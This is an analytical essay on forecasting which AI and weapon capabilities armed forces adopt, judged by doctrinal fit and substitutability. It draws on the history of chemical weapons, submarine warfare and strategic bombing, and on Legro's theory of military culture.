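# Military doctrine and substitutability as predictors of which AI capabilities armed forces adopt

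## What it means for an armed force to adopt a weapon or an AI system

Armed forces adopt some weapons and give up others, and how horrifying a weapon is does not determine which. The United States, Russia and India all keep nuclear weapons, and none has joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet each has destroyed the chemical weapons it declared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a review of past attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth point out that nuclear weapons cause more suffering and kill more civilians than gas. They attribute states' different treatment of the two mainly to military value. Nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive advantage, while for most states the advantage of gas does not outweigh the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation in kind.

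Military value is a loose idea, though, and inferring it from the outcome (the army kept the weapon, so the weapon must have been valuable) explains nothing. Two narrower factors are easier to assess in advance. Doctrinal fit is how well a capability helps the force fight the way it already plans to fight. Substitutability is how well something the force already has, or could get more easily, does the same job. The two-factor hypothesis predicts that a force will adopt a capability when fit is good and substitutability is low, and will neglect or abandon it when fit is poor and substitutes are available. It gives no firm answer when the two factors pull in opposite directions. Evidence that armies regularly ignored weapons that suited their plans and had no substitute, or came to rely on weapons that fit poorly and had ready substitutes, would count against the hypothesis.

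No single author has established this as a theory. The idea that doctrine matters comes from historians of chemical warfare, who noticed that gas never fit the way armies meant to fight. The idea that substitutability matters is related to work on arms control. Scharre and Lamberth summarize two legal scholars on this subject. Rebecca Crootof finds that weapons offering the "only means of accomplishing certain goals" are hard to ban, and Sean Watts finds that states resist limits on weapons they have already built into their operations. Both were asking why bans succeed or fail. It is reasonable to guess that armies adopt weapons for the same reasons they refuse to give them up, but only the cases can support that guess.

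### The stages of adoption

An armed force has adopted a capability when it buys the capability in quantity, trains with it, includes it in its plans and uses it. Research and stockpiling alone do not amount to adoption. The process can be divided into five stages: research, stockpiling, fielding (issue to the forces that would use the capability), assimilation (ordinary units expect to use it and commanders plan around it) and use. A capability can stall at any stage, as poison gas has at most of them.

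Scientists investigated a huge number of toxic compounds as possible weapons, but armies used or stockpiled only about 70 in the twentieth century, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999). Besides being poisonous, an agent had to be safe enough to handle, last for long periods in storage without corroding its container, resist air and moisture, and survive the heat and shock of the shell that scattered it.

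During the Second World War, the United States made large numbers of gas bombs and shells, but sent only masks and other protective equipment overseas in great quantity, as Meselson (1969) recounts in *Why Not Poison?*, a review of Brown's *Chemical Warfare* (1968). But some gas was shipped, and Weekly (1988), in *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare*, describes an Allied supply ship that blew up in the Italian harbor of Bari with 100 tons of mustard gas bombs aboard. Both accounts are consistent with American policy, which was to keep enough gas within reach for a serious reply to a German or Japanese attack, but too little to start a full-scale gas war.

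After the war, adoption stalled at a later stage. Meselson noted that by 1969 rockets and mortar rounds filled with nerve agent were standard items in the American arsenal. More than twenty years later, Brown (1991), in *New Forces Influencing CW Deterrence*, still saw an "abiding unwillingness of the US professional force to sustain a chemical 'posture'". Brown had seen that reluctance up close, having helped to formulate AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine of the 1980s, for its armored forces. The army had officially approved chemical munitions available but did not want to fight with them.

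An assimilated weapon may also go unfired. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet armies have trained with them and planned around them for decades, because a weapon meant to deter serves its purpose mainly by being ready. Lack of use is therefore little evidence about the earlier stages of adoption. By Weekly's figure, the belligerents of the Second World War had readied more than half a million tons of chemical weapons by 1945, but outside China they used almost no gas on the battlefield. From that record alone, an observer can't tell whether armies had assimilated gas, as they later did nuclear weapons, or merely held surplus stock.

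An armed force can also use a weapon without assimilating it. Japanese forces used gas against China from 1937, and the Chinese had counted 886 instances by 1939. *The Proliferation of Chemical Weapons* (Weekly, 1989) treats the campaign as field testing against an enemy that could not retaliate. The results disappointed the Japanese, who had let their preparations decline by 1941. Later in the war, with their home islands exposed to American retaliation, they ended production and withdrew chemical stocks from units in the field.

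### Assimilation

The idea behind the fourth stage, assimilation, goes back to Brown's 1968 book, which began as a doctoral dissertation by a serving army officer. Brown asked why "a major weapon employed in one conflict was not carried forward" into the next. The book weighs political, economic and psychological restraints, but its conclusion gives most weight to the soldiers, who had so little interest in gas that the question of using it hardly reached the civilians who would have had to decide. Brown used the term itself in the 1991 note, writing that "Assimilation of CW [chemical warfare] by national military establishments" was no more certain than it had ever been.

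Brown's reasons were practical. Troops in a contaminated area had to eat, sleep, give orders and fire their weapons in protective gear, and cleaning a single mile of road was an enormous task. Meselson quotes Brown's sentence "Gas substituted for nothing", which meant that gas relieved an army of none of its existing burdens. Every shell, truck and gun still had to reach the front, and now the gas did too. Brown did not mean that nothing else could do the job of gas, which would count in favor of gas under the two-factor hypothesis.

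Weekly, a US Army officer who drew on Brown, wrote of "nonassimilation by the military establishment" and compared gas with the tank and the airplane, the two other great innovations of the First World War. Military leaders came to regard the tank and the airplane as essential, but none of the major powers' commanders accepted gas in the same way. Weekly ranked this below fear of retaliation as a reason for restraint, so doctrine may have played only a supporting part.

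The fullest definition is in Zanders's lecture slides, *Armament and Disarmament in a Changing Security Environment* (2008). They define assimilation as the process of reconciling a state's military and political imperatives over a type of weapon, within the limits of the state's material base (territory, resources, industry, science), until the weapon becomes "an integral part of current mainstream military doctrine". A program runs on a military and a political track at the same time. Its promoters need doctrine and operational guidance on the first and money and permission on the second, and trouble on either can stop the program.

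Zanders uses a notation for the possible outcomes. B is the weapon as its promoters first conceived it, and B′ is the weapon the force ends up with. ΔB is the sum of the costs of overcoming every obstacle between the two, whether a technical failure, a budget fight, a legal objection or a general who sees no use for the weapon. Each obstacle has some cost, even if it is only the lost chance to do something else.

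- If ΔB = 0, the force gets what its planners first imagined, at no unplanned cost.
- If 0 < ΔB < ∞, it gets a compromise. The American binary nerve agents of the 1980s, which formed only when two chemicals mixed, were less pure than the older kind. Their supporters accepted this in return for weapons that were easier to make, store and transport, and safer for the troops handling them.
- If ΔB = ∞, the price is too high and the force never produces or deploys the weapon.

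This improves on older theories of armament, which traced new weapons to foreign threats, bureaucratic interests or the momentum of technology. Those theories mostly started from an existing weapon and worked backward, so they explained little about weapons that failed. But Zanders acknowledges that the model describes how states arm without explaining why, and that its predictive power is limited. Assimilation is therefore best treated as the outcome to forecast, with fit and substitutability as possible predictors.

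### What doctrine is and where to find it

Holley (2004), a historian and retired US Air Force general, defines doctrine in *Technology and Military Doctrine* as "what is officially approved to be taught" about how to carry out a military objective. Strategy, by contrast, concerns what a force should try to achieve. If an ally defects, a force may have to change its strategy overnight, but its approved way of crossing a river stays the same. Most doctrine generalizes from experience in combat, tests and exercises. It guides officers without binding them, so a subordinate who has lost contact with headquarters will probably still act in line with the larger operation.

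For forecasting, doctrine is better defined slightly more widely, as a force's taught and shared account of how it will fight, written or not. What schools teach and units rehearse is better evidence of doctrine than manuals are. Holley warns that even the most carefully edited manual does little good if officers lack the education to use it. Holley also extends doctrine to personnel, purchasing and logistics, so budgets and promotions are worth reading as well. Holley quotes an American brigadier general who complained in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that officers far ahead of the practice of their time seldom reach high rank. If that is right, the careers of a capability's champions are good evidence of whether the force will adopt it.

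None of these signs is reliable alone. Spending, for example, can rise shortly before a government gives up a weapon. Meselson put the annual American budget for chemical and biological warfare at under $10 million in the early 1950s and reported a figure of $350 million by 1969. SIPRI (1971), the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that the US government soon afterwards renounced biological weapons altogether and gave up the first use of chemical ones.

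Enthusiasm inside a specialist branch can mislead in the same way. Late in the Pacific war, the US Chemical Warfare Service recommended gas as the most promising weapon against Japanese troops dug into caves, but a study by the War Department's General Staff was less favorable. The word "mainstream" in Zanders's definition matters because nearly every new capability has support from some office.

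If assimilation means entering doctrine, the claim that weapons which fit doctrine get assimilated is nearly circular. It has content only if the analyst judges fit against doctrine as it stood before the weapon arrived. Doctrine also changes, often slowly. Holley describes equipment that reaches the troops in quantity "only to languish there, marginally exploited", and cites the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan's explanation that one or two energetic people can improve a weapon, but a change in tactics has to overcome the inertia of a whole profession. Because doctrine may change long after a weapon arrives, a forecast of adoption is hard to prove wrong unless it gives a date.

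### Why "military AI" is too broad to forecast

A gas shell has a specific use, so an analyst can ask whether that use suits a force and whether something else already serves it. AI as a whole has no single use. Scharre and Lamberth class it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Armed forces used the engine to power submarines and aircraft, and they used chemistry to make poison gas as well as the propellants and high explosives that every army still uses. A prediction in 1900 that armies would adopt modern chemistry would have been correct, but it would not have helped anyone foresee what would happen to gas.

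Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, take the argument further and sort military systems by whether they support decisions, control weapons, help with logistics and missions, or run the military bureaucracy. They worry that criticism of one kind of system often does not carry over to another. Forecasts have the same problem, even within a single category. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of their examples, merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Clearview AI's product recognizes faces, using what the company says are 10 billion images. Both support decisions, but MetaConstellation competes with staffs of human analysts and older software, while Clearview's product competes with identity papers and informants, so forecasts have to consider each system's substitutes separately.

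Copying software costs almost nothing, so having many copies of a program is weak evidence that an armed force has adopted it. A contract or a successful trial shows only that the program has moved beyond research. Better evidence is that units train with it and that their commanders would have to change their plans without it.

Three types of military AI application differ enough to need separate forecasts. The first is decision-support software, which gathers and analyses data and suggests targets, plans or priorities to people who then decide. Tools of this general kind date from the 1970s, long before machine learning improved them. The second is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The boundary of this category is not always clear, since a drone that loses its radio link and homes in on a target its operator has already chosen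 is closer to a guided missile than to an autonomous weapon. The third is automation in nuclear command, which covers software used at any stage from the warning of an attack to the order to launch. The same image-recognition model could be used in all three, to flag a vehicle for an analyst, steer a munition onto it or report a mobile missile launcher to a nuclear command post. An armed force might welcome the first use and still forbid the last.

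## Doctrinal fit: whether a capability suits how a force plans to fight

Doctrinal fit is how far a capability helps a force do what its doctrine already calls for. Analysts judge it for one use of the capability, by one force, at one date. A submarine may suit one navy and not another, and a navy may want submarines as scouts but have no plans to use them against merchant ships. To judge fit, an analyst compares what the force would need in order to use the capability (supplies, training, control from above, a certain pace of movement) with what it already plans, teaches and rehearses.

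Fit is different from effectiveness. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's main expected enemy was Japan, which depended on seaborne trade. Britain could not afford enough battleships for a Pacific war, and submarines offered a cheaper way to blockade Japan, but the navy never seriously considered using them for this. Legro (1994) cites this case in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* as evidence that a service's beliefs do not simply follow from its strategic situation. The Royal Air Force (RAF) made the opposite mistake. Bombing Germany suited its plans so well that, in Legro's view, its leaders could not see how far the results fell short.

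A new weapon can also fit how a force plans to fight better than an old one. The RAF embraced strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry far from the front), although it broke sharply with First World War practice. The British army, by contrast, had used gas extensively in that war but neglected it afterwards.

A capability does not fit a force's doctrine just because a few enthusiasts support it. Hugh Dowding, who had led Britain's fighter force in 1940, wrote in a 1942 draft article that "mustard gas should be used in an air attack on Germany". The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the British services, disapproved, and Dowding had to delete the sentence. Fit also does not cover whether a state has the money and organizational flexibility to adopt an innovation, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity.

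### Mission, command style and identity

A capability can suit a force's mission and still clash with its style of command or its sense of what it is for.

Mission fit depends on the tasks a force gives priority. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, consistently put the destruction of enemy air power first and support for the army and navy second. Anything resembling strategic bombing came last, so a campaign against cities would have served its lowest priority. Even the heavy bombers best suited to long-range raids had to be able to dive, which made them worse at those raids.

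The German army had trouble with gas partly because of its command style. Under *Auftragstaktik*, a commander set the goal and subordinates decided how to reach it. But using gas in an attack required central control, presumably because units advancing on their own initiative could run into their own side's cloud. The same problem could arise for any army that fights by what Stephen Biddle calls the modern system, which relies on dispersal, movement and delegated command.

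Identity is what members of a service believe the service is for. The interwar Royal Navy regarded the battleship as the "final arbiter" of combat at sea and the submarine as a tool of weaker powers. Fit with a service's identity is the hardest kind to establish, because members can disagree about what that identity is. Former Marines objected that Force Design 2030, a plan to reorganize the US Marine Corps and change how it would fight, was contrary to the Corps's identity and purpose. Diplomatic Courier's *Targeting Victory in a Time of Change* defends the plan by arguing that improvising and adapting is what Marines do. If an identity can support both conclusions, it cannot be used to predict anything until someone specifies which tasks and units it protects.

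### Legro's theory of military culture

Legro argues that organizational culture, the beliefs inside an armed service about the right way to fight, explains why Britain and Germany broke some of the limits on warfare they had accepted before the Second World War and kept others. Legro borrowed the concept from business research on why Japanese firms outperformed Western ones with similar formal structures. Doctrine comes partly from culture, so Legro's findings are close, though imperfect, evidence about doctrinal fit.

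A service's culture perpetuates itself. The service promotes officers who share its dominant beliefs and gives the rest little authority. Officers discount facts that contradict those beliefs. The service also funds the methods it favors, and after years of funding and practice these look more feasible than the alternatives, whether or not they are better. When war comes, the government has to choose among the plans and forces its services have prepared. It also depends heavily on their advice, because few civilians understand military operations and there is little time to change the plans.

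The theory predicts that when a means of warfare suits a service's culture, the service will prepare to use it, treat an enemy's accident as deliberate, publicize the incident and stress the advantages of escalating. When the means clashes with the culture, the service will do little planning for it and try to avoid accidents. It will also play down reports of enemy use, accept that an incident was unintended and resist using the incident for propaganda.

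Legro tested these predictions against three older theories:

- **Friction** is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the chance events that upset plans in war. It implies that unintended escalation is likeliest when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
- **The security dilemma** arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. It implies that escalation is likely when striking first brings a large advantage, or when a state might lose its weapons by waiting.
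- **Traditional organization theory** holds that all military bureaucracies want autonomy, growth and certainty, and that in war they press to use every means available. It implies escalation wherever a force has routines for using a weapon.

### Britain and Germany in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments and the public condemned three means of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and gas. Britain and Germany entered the war in 1939 wanting to observe limits on all three. Because the cases come from one war, differences in what was at stake cannot explain the different outcomes. Legro (1996), in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, calls decisions on the use of force in war "least likely" cases for a cultural theory, since most scholars expect material pressures to dominate them.

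#### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

The London Protocol of 1936 reaffirmed that submarines could not sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people aboard. Hitler wanted to avoid conflict with Britain and the United States, so German submarines sailed with strict orders to obey it. But Karl Dönitz, their commander, had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade and trained crews to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity. The crews had so little training in telling targets apart that they needed the rules explained to them on the eve of war.

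On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, claimed he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser that was zigzagging without lights. In fact the liner was lit and was not zigzagging, the evening was clear, and the submarine had come close enough for its crew to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. When the news reached Germany, Hitler and the head of the navy did not believe a German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought it quite possible. By October, Germany was attacking British shipping largely without restriction.

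British submarines trained for scouting and for occasional attacks on warships, and their crews had hunted other submarines successfully. Their first attack of the war was on another British submarine, the *Oxley*, by mistake. In December the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The submarine surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove the *Salmon* off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could have torpedoed it legally.

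These incidents fit the theory well, but each depended on one captain's decision. The *Salmon*'s captain reported feeling bound by international law, which the navy had stressed to submarine commanders at the start of the war. Orders alone do not explain the difference, because Dönitz had also reminded the German captains of theirs. Still, another German captain might have let the *Athenia* pass.

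#### Bombing of non-military targets

No treaty covered bombing, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war to spare undefended civilians and cities. On the night of May 11, 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and on May 15 the British government approved a strategic offensive against Germany. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked under the pressure of the battle for France, or that the RAF had acted on its own. The Luftwaffe kept supporting the army's advance and continued to show restraint toward British cities after France fell.

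On August 24, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London and hit the capital, causing light damage and four deaths. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. The scale of the German raid suggested an accident, and Churchill had already shown interest in July in bombing Berlin.

Legro argues that the British responded as they did because of the RAF's culture. Hugh Trenchard, its early chief, believed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. He was known for keeping only officers who agreed, and new staff and cadet colleges spread the philosophy. Before the war, Churchill doubted that terrorizing civilians could bring victory. When he became prime minister in May 1940, the RAF was lobbying for an offensive, and by July he was calling for a "devastating, exterminating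 attack" by heavy bombers and saw no other way through.

Bombing is Legro's best evidence against the idea that fear of retaliation explains restraint. In May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because Britain seemed weaker than Germany in the air. If fear had determined policy, Britain should have been the more cautious side, but it escalated while Germany held back.

Hitler's hope for peace with Britain also partly explains German restraint. Some historians have suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw the Luftwaffe away from British fighter bases, though Legro finds little direct evidence for this.

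#### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of chemical weapons, and when war began, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect it. Neither used gas against the other, despite extensive preparations and repeated incidents.

British officers remembered gas from the First World War as a weapon that complicated the battlefield, gave special privileges to the companies that used it and let civilian chemists interfere. The army was a loose collection of traditional regiments that looked down on technical officers. It put gas under a Director of Artillery whose gunners cared more about their horses than their equipment. The use of gas also depended heavily on local weather and terrain, and the army had no central war plan around which to develop it.

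Gas suited the RAF better, since its bombers could have dropped it on cities. The fit was tolerable, but the RAF had substitutes it trusted more, high explosives and incendiaries. The army also controlled gas development, and the RAF was willing to give up the option when gas threatened to take money from those other bombs. In 1944 the Chiefs of Staff, led by the RAF, again refused to cut loads of high explosives and incendiaries to make room for gas.

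British leaders repeatedly played down incidents that they could have used to justify using gas. In 1940 the War Office rejected a proposal to threaten retaliation if Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and ruled that any Italian use should not be publicized. In 1942 the army preferred to ignore strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China, because a gas war might spread to India. After German bombs hit a supply ship carrying gas at Bari in December 1943, the Allies censored medical reports and tried to keep the disaster secret, although by Legro's figure it killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers.

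The German army planned to win by breaking through quickly, advancing deep into the enemy's rear and encircling its forces. Gas equipment and munitions would have clogged its supply lines, and gas casualties needed intensive care. When Polish defenders used mustard gas at the Jasło bridge in 1939, killing several Germans, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. The assumption was correct, though Legro thinks it came more from hope than from analysis. General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, blocked a Foreign Ministry plan to use the incident for propaganda.

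In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the Germans conceded only that a single gas bomb might have fallen, and took no action. At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and sent gas drifting toward the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him. In 1945, with the country collapsing, Germany gave its gas stocks priority for scarce transport so that they would not give the Allies a pretext to use gas.

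### How the theory did against its rivals

Legro scored each theory on whether it predicted an accident or escalation in seven situations. The last row is the total of correct predictions, excluding the *Oxley* for the two theories where Legro marked it as uncertain.

| Situation | Accident or escalation? | Culture | Traditional organization theory | Security dilemma | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
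| German submarines (*Athenia*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| British submarines (*Oxley*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| British submarines (*Bremen*) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| British bombing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| German bombing | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| British gas | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German gas | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Correct** | | **7 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **2 of 6** | **2 of 6** |

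Traditional organization theory predicted escalation in every case, so it was right only about the cases that did escalate. This is the clearest result of the comparison because it contradicts the common assumption that armed forces at war always push to escalate. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) goes further and argues that military cultures shaped what governments wanted more than the balance of power or international norms did.

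The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legro both judged the cultures and scored the theories, and the seven rows cover only two countries in one war. Friction is also difficult to score. Legro admits that it is hard to falsify, and argues in the text that it implies equal odds of escalation in all the submarine incidents, which a "no" in the table does not capture.

The table has no column for fear of retaliation because Legro left out strategic calculation, since the study concerned escalation that states did not want. For gas, however, strategic calculation predicts the same outcome as culture. The War Office wanted to keep the Italian reports quiet partly so that Germany would not conclude that Britain feared a gas war. Legro points out that the Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept evidence of Japanese gas use in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. That supports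 the cultural argument, although Germany could still have retaliated in Europe if the Allies had started a gas war in Asia.

Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives more weight to practical reasons. When the war began, many of Germany's newest agents were not in a form that its forces could deliver. Germany then put less emphasis on gas because of early victories with conventional weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials. Fear of Allied retaliation also significantly influenced the armed forces.

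Substitutability also predicts much of this pattern. Britain's surface fleet cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas early in the war, so British submarines had less need to attack trade. In mid-1940 Germany's army had just beaten France, while Churchill saw no way to defeat Germany except by bombing. Legro's cases are therefore consistent with the two-factor hypothesis, but they can't show how much fit mattered on its own.

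They also concern use, the last stage of adoption. Poor fit had not stopped either country from researching and stockpiling gas weapons, but it seems to have mattered later, when someone had to argue for using them.

### Why fit can change

Legro mostly sets aside where cultures come from and how they change. Two influential accounts of military innovation address these questions but differ on who brings about change.

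In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen (1984) tested two explanations of interwar doctrine on the German Blitzkrieg, the British air defense system and the French army's defensive doctrine. Organization theory traces doctrine to the interests of military bureaucracies, while balance-of-power theory traces it to threats from other states. Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* summarizes Posen's view as top-down change driven largely by civilian leaders. On this account, a capability that fits doctrine badly when threats are low may fit well once a rival grows dangerous and a government makes its officers respond.

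British air defense would have been hard to forecast from military culture alone. The RAF believed in bombers, yet Britain entered the Second World War with a fighter defense system. An analyst in the early 1930s who had read only the RAF's doctrine would have rated fighter defense a poor fit and probably failed to predict its adoption.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen found that civilian leaders had little influence on military innovation. Change starts inside a service, when senior officers respond to a new security environment with a new theory of victory, an account of what the next war will be like and how to win it. The theory creates new critical tasks, and the service must then set up a promotion path for officers who specialize in them. Without that path, the specialists leave or stay junior, and the capability does not last. The process can take decades and mostly happens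 in peacetime, because war leaves too little time to reorganize.

Ukraine's experience is evidence against that timetable. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, writes that Ukrainian units began using commercial drones to make up for Russia's larger numbers. Small units and volunteers worked out tactics, and the successful ones attracted money. In February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. Zhuiko concludes that Rosen described the limits of industrial-age armies, and that rapid feedback from combat and commercial technology have since removed those limits.

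Ukraine shows that a judgment of fit can go out of date within two years, although one country fighting for survival is weak evidence about forces at peace, which do not get daily feedback from combat. A forecaster should therefore record what would change the judgment. Posen's work suggests watching for a new threat and for civilian intervention, and Rosen's for a senior sponsor and the promotion of specialists.

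### How to judge fit before the outcome is known

Citing the RAF's bombers as proof that bombing fit its doctrine doesn't explain why the RAF adopted them, since the same reasoning would work for any weapon a force has adopted. Hindsight can cause the same problem less obviously, because an analyst who knows that an army never used gas can easily pick out the parts of its doctrine that gas would have disrupted.

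An analyst could have read some of Legro's evidence before the war. Legro cites an official committee report of 1920 for the Royal Navy's attachment to the battleship, and instructions issued in 1935 for the Luftwaffe's priorities. For the clash between gas and German doctrine, however, Legro relies on postwar works, including a 1949 history by Hermann Ochsner, who had headed German chemical warfare. Ochsner had expert knowledge, but he wrote knowing the outcome. The prediction for gas is therefore less secure than those for submarines and bombing.

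Other scholars have doubted whether culture can support predictions at all. Michael Desch argued in 1998 that cultural variables are often hard to define and measure, and that scholars who treat every culture as unique have no systematic basis for a forecast. Duffield replied in *Isms and Schisms* (1999), an exchange between Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, that material power is no easier to measure. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, for example, included population, territory, political stability and competence among a state's capabilities without ranking them. Duffield added that even a unique culture can yield a testable prediction if it has observable effects on behavior.

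To make such a prediction, an analyst should first choose a date, define the capability and its intended use, and list what it would demand of the force. Only records from before that date should count as evidence. The usual signs of doctrine would each have been informative in the 1930s:

- **Manuals and war plans:** The Luftwaffe's ranked strategic bombing below air superiority and support for the army and navy.
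- **Exercises and training:** German submarine crews practiced aggressive attack far more than they practiced sparing civilian ships.
- **Budgets and equipment:** German submarines had listening gear designed for finding merchant ships, while the gear on British submarines was for finding other submarines.
- **Promotion boards:** Trenchard's selection of officers was a good guide to what the RAF would recommend in 1940.

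The analyst can then rate each kind of record as favorable, neutral or unfavorable to the capability, and publish the ratings with a forecast and a deadline. A second person should rate the same records independently. Historical cases are hard to rate without hindsight, because almost anyone qualified to read a German manual of the 1930s already knows that Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Forecasts about weapons whose outcome is not yet known are a fairer test.

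Researchers can code a force's doctrine carefully and still disagree about it. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the Luftwaffe did emphasize strategic bombing. Legro accepts that some of its officers did, but thinks they never dominated the service. Both have studied the same air force, so more documents might not settle the question.

An analyst also has to decide which service's doctrine matters. Gas fit badly with the doctrine of the British army, which controlled its development, but reasonably well with that of the RAF, which would have dropped much of it. Analysts also have no agreed way to weigh mission, command style and identity when they conflict. The safest course is to choose the weights before making the forecast and to report whether different weights would have reversed it.

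## Substitutability: whether something else already does the job

Whether a new capability has a substitute depends on the mission it would serve. An alternative that serves the same mission counts as a substitute even if it looks nothing like the new capability. For example, commanders lay anti-personnel landmines to stop enemy soldiers from crossing a piece of ground. Artillery, sensors, patrols or a different defensive plan might also stop them, but an analyst who looks only for similar devices will miss these alternatives.

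In 2001, a committee of the US National Academies looked for ways to replace landmines. In *Alternatives Available Today*, it first asked whether changes in tactics could make up for the loss of mines, then considered other weapons. It scored the weapons but could only describe the changes in tactics. Studies of this kind probably underrate substitutes that nobody manufactures, because those are harder to measure. The committee also quoted Jane's, a defense publisher, which judged in 1997 that extensive American studies had found no practical substitute for mines.

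Comparing equipment is also hard. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, discusses cost per effect, the money it takes to achieve a given outcome. This figure can change with small choices, such as whether to count money already spent or the price of replacing a system no longer in production.

### Value over replacement

A simple formula combines these comparisons:

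Value over replacement = benefit of the new capability − benefit of the best alternative − switching costs

Both benefits are for the same mission, net of each option's running costs. Switching costs are the expense, retraining and political difficulty of the change itself, including the work of connecting new equipment to old and objections from allies, the public or a rival service. All the terms need a common unit, so someone has to judge how much success in the mission is worth. The formula is a way to organize the comparison rather than an established theory, and its results are only as reliable as those judgments.

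Suppose two navies are considering the same explosive sea drone to keep enemy warships away from their coasts. One already has submarines, strike aircraft and anti-ship missiles, while the other has a few patrol boats. The numbers below are invented, on a scale where keeping every enemy ship away is worth 100 points.

| Invented points | Well-equipped navy | Poorly equipped navy |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the sea drone | 60 | 60 |
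| Benefit of the best alternative | 50 | 10 |
| Switching costs | 8 | 8 |
| **Value over replacement** | **2** | **42** |

The drone performs equally well for both navies, but it is worth 21 times as much to the poorer one. If switching costs rose from 8 points to 12, perhaps because submarine officers fought the program, the well-equipped navy would lose 2 points by adopting the drone, while the poorer navy would still gain 38.

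Ukraine's position resembled that of the poorer navy. The Fox News opinion article *US military is powerful enough to crush enemies* puts the price of a Ukrainian Magura V5 sea drone at roughly $250,000 to $300,000, and credits these drones with forcing Russia's Black Sea Fleet to withdraw from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, the Russian withdrawal from most of the Black Sea let Ukraine resume grain exports. Ukrainian missiles also contributed, sinking the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022, but they were scarce, and Ukraine had no surface warships to send instead.

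Poorer forces may also choose better. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that constraints push America's adversaries toward military AI that is more lethal in practice than what well-funded Western procurement produces. Under the formula, such a pattern could also arise because a force with worse alternatives gains more from the same purchase, even if it is no better at buying.

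Rich forces often face high switching costs as well, because a new capability has to compete for money with programs that already have supporters. Another War on the Rocks article estimates that at most 10 percent of the US Defense Department's technology development projects in a budget cycle can become lasting capabilities before the cost of running them damages programs the department already funds. Switching costs also depend partly on earlier design choices. *Balancing Switching Costs and Opportunity Costs*, by Halper and Daly, recommends modular systems with open interfaces, which make it easier to swap in new technology.

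### Substitutes, complements and replacements

A substitute does the same job as the new capability, so a force that already has one gains less from the new capability. A complement increases the usefulness of something the force already has. A replacement does every important job of an older system, so the force can retire that system.

Complements reverse the pattern in the sea drone example, since well-equipped forces should want them more than poorly equipped ones. A laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to a target, is very useful to an army with thousands of tanks but useless to one without guns. In *Evaluate Like We Operate*, Sharp and Hacker propose judging weapons in the groups that fight together instead of one at a time. The formula should likewise count a complement's benefit as the improvement in the whole group.

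An old weapon can make a new one unnecessary by doing the new one's job, but a new weapon makes an old one redundant only if it does all of the old one's jobs. Small drones have not made traditional air power redundant. In the blog post *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, Vernon writes that they have transformed the work of army helicopters and frontline air defense, but thinks they only partly substitute for traditional air power, such as strikes in close support of ground troops. The Hoover Institution (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the 2026 Iran war, in which the United States still needed aircraft carriers, airbases and planes to deliver heavy payloads over long distances day after day.

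An air force can adopt large numbers of drones without retiring any crewed aircraft, so keeping those aircraft is not evidence that the drones have failed. If it can retire the crewed aircraft, the savings make switching less expensive, but political opposition may grow because pilots have careers to protect.

### What the history of weapons bans adds

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a legal study, Crootof (2015) reviewed attempts to ban nine kinds of weapon or attack, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and identified eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. One is that armed forces can achieve the same objective by other means. Most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do things no other weapon of the time could.

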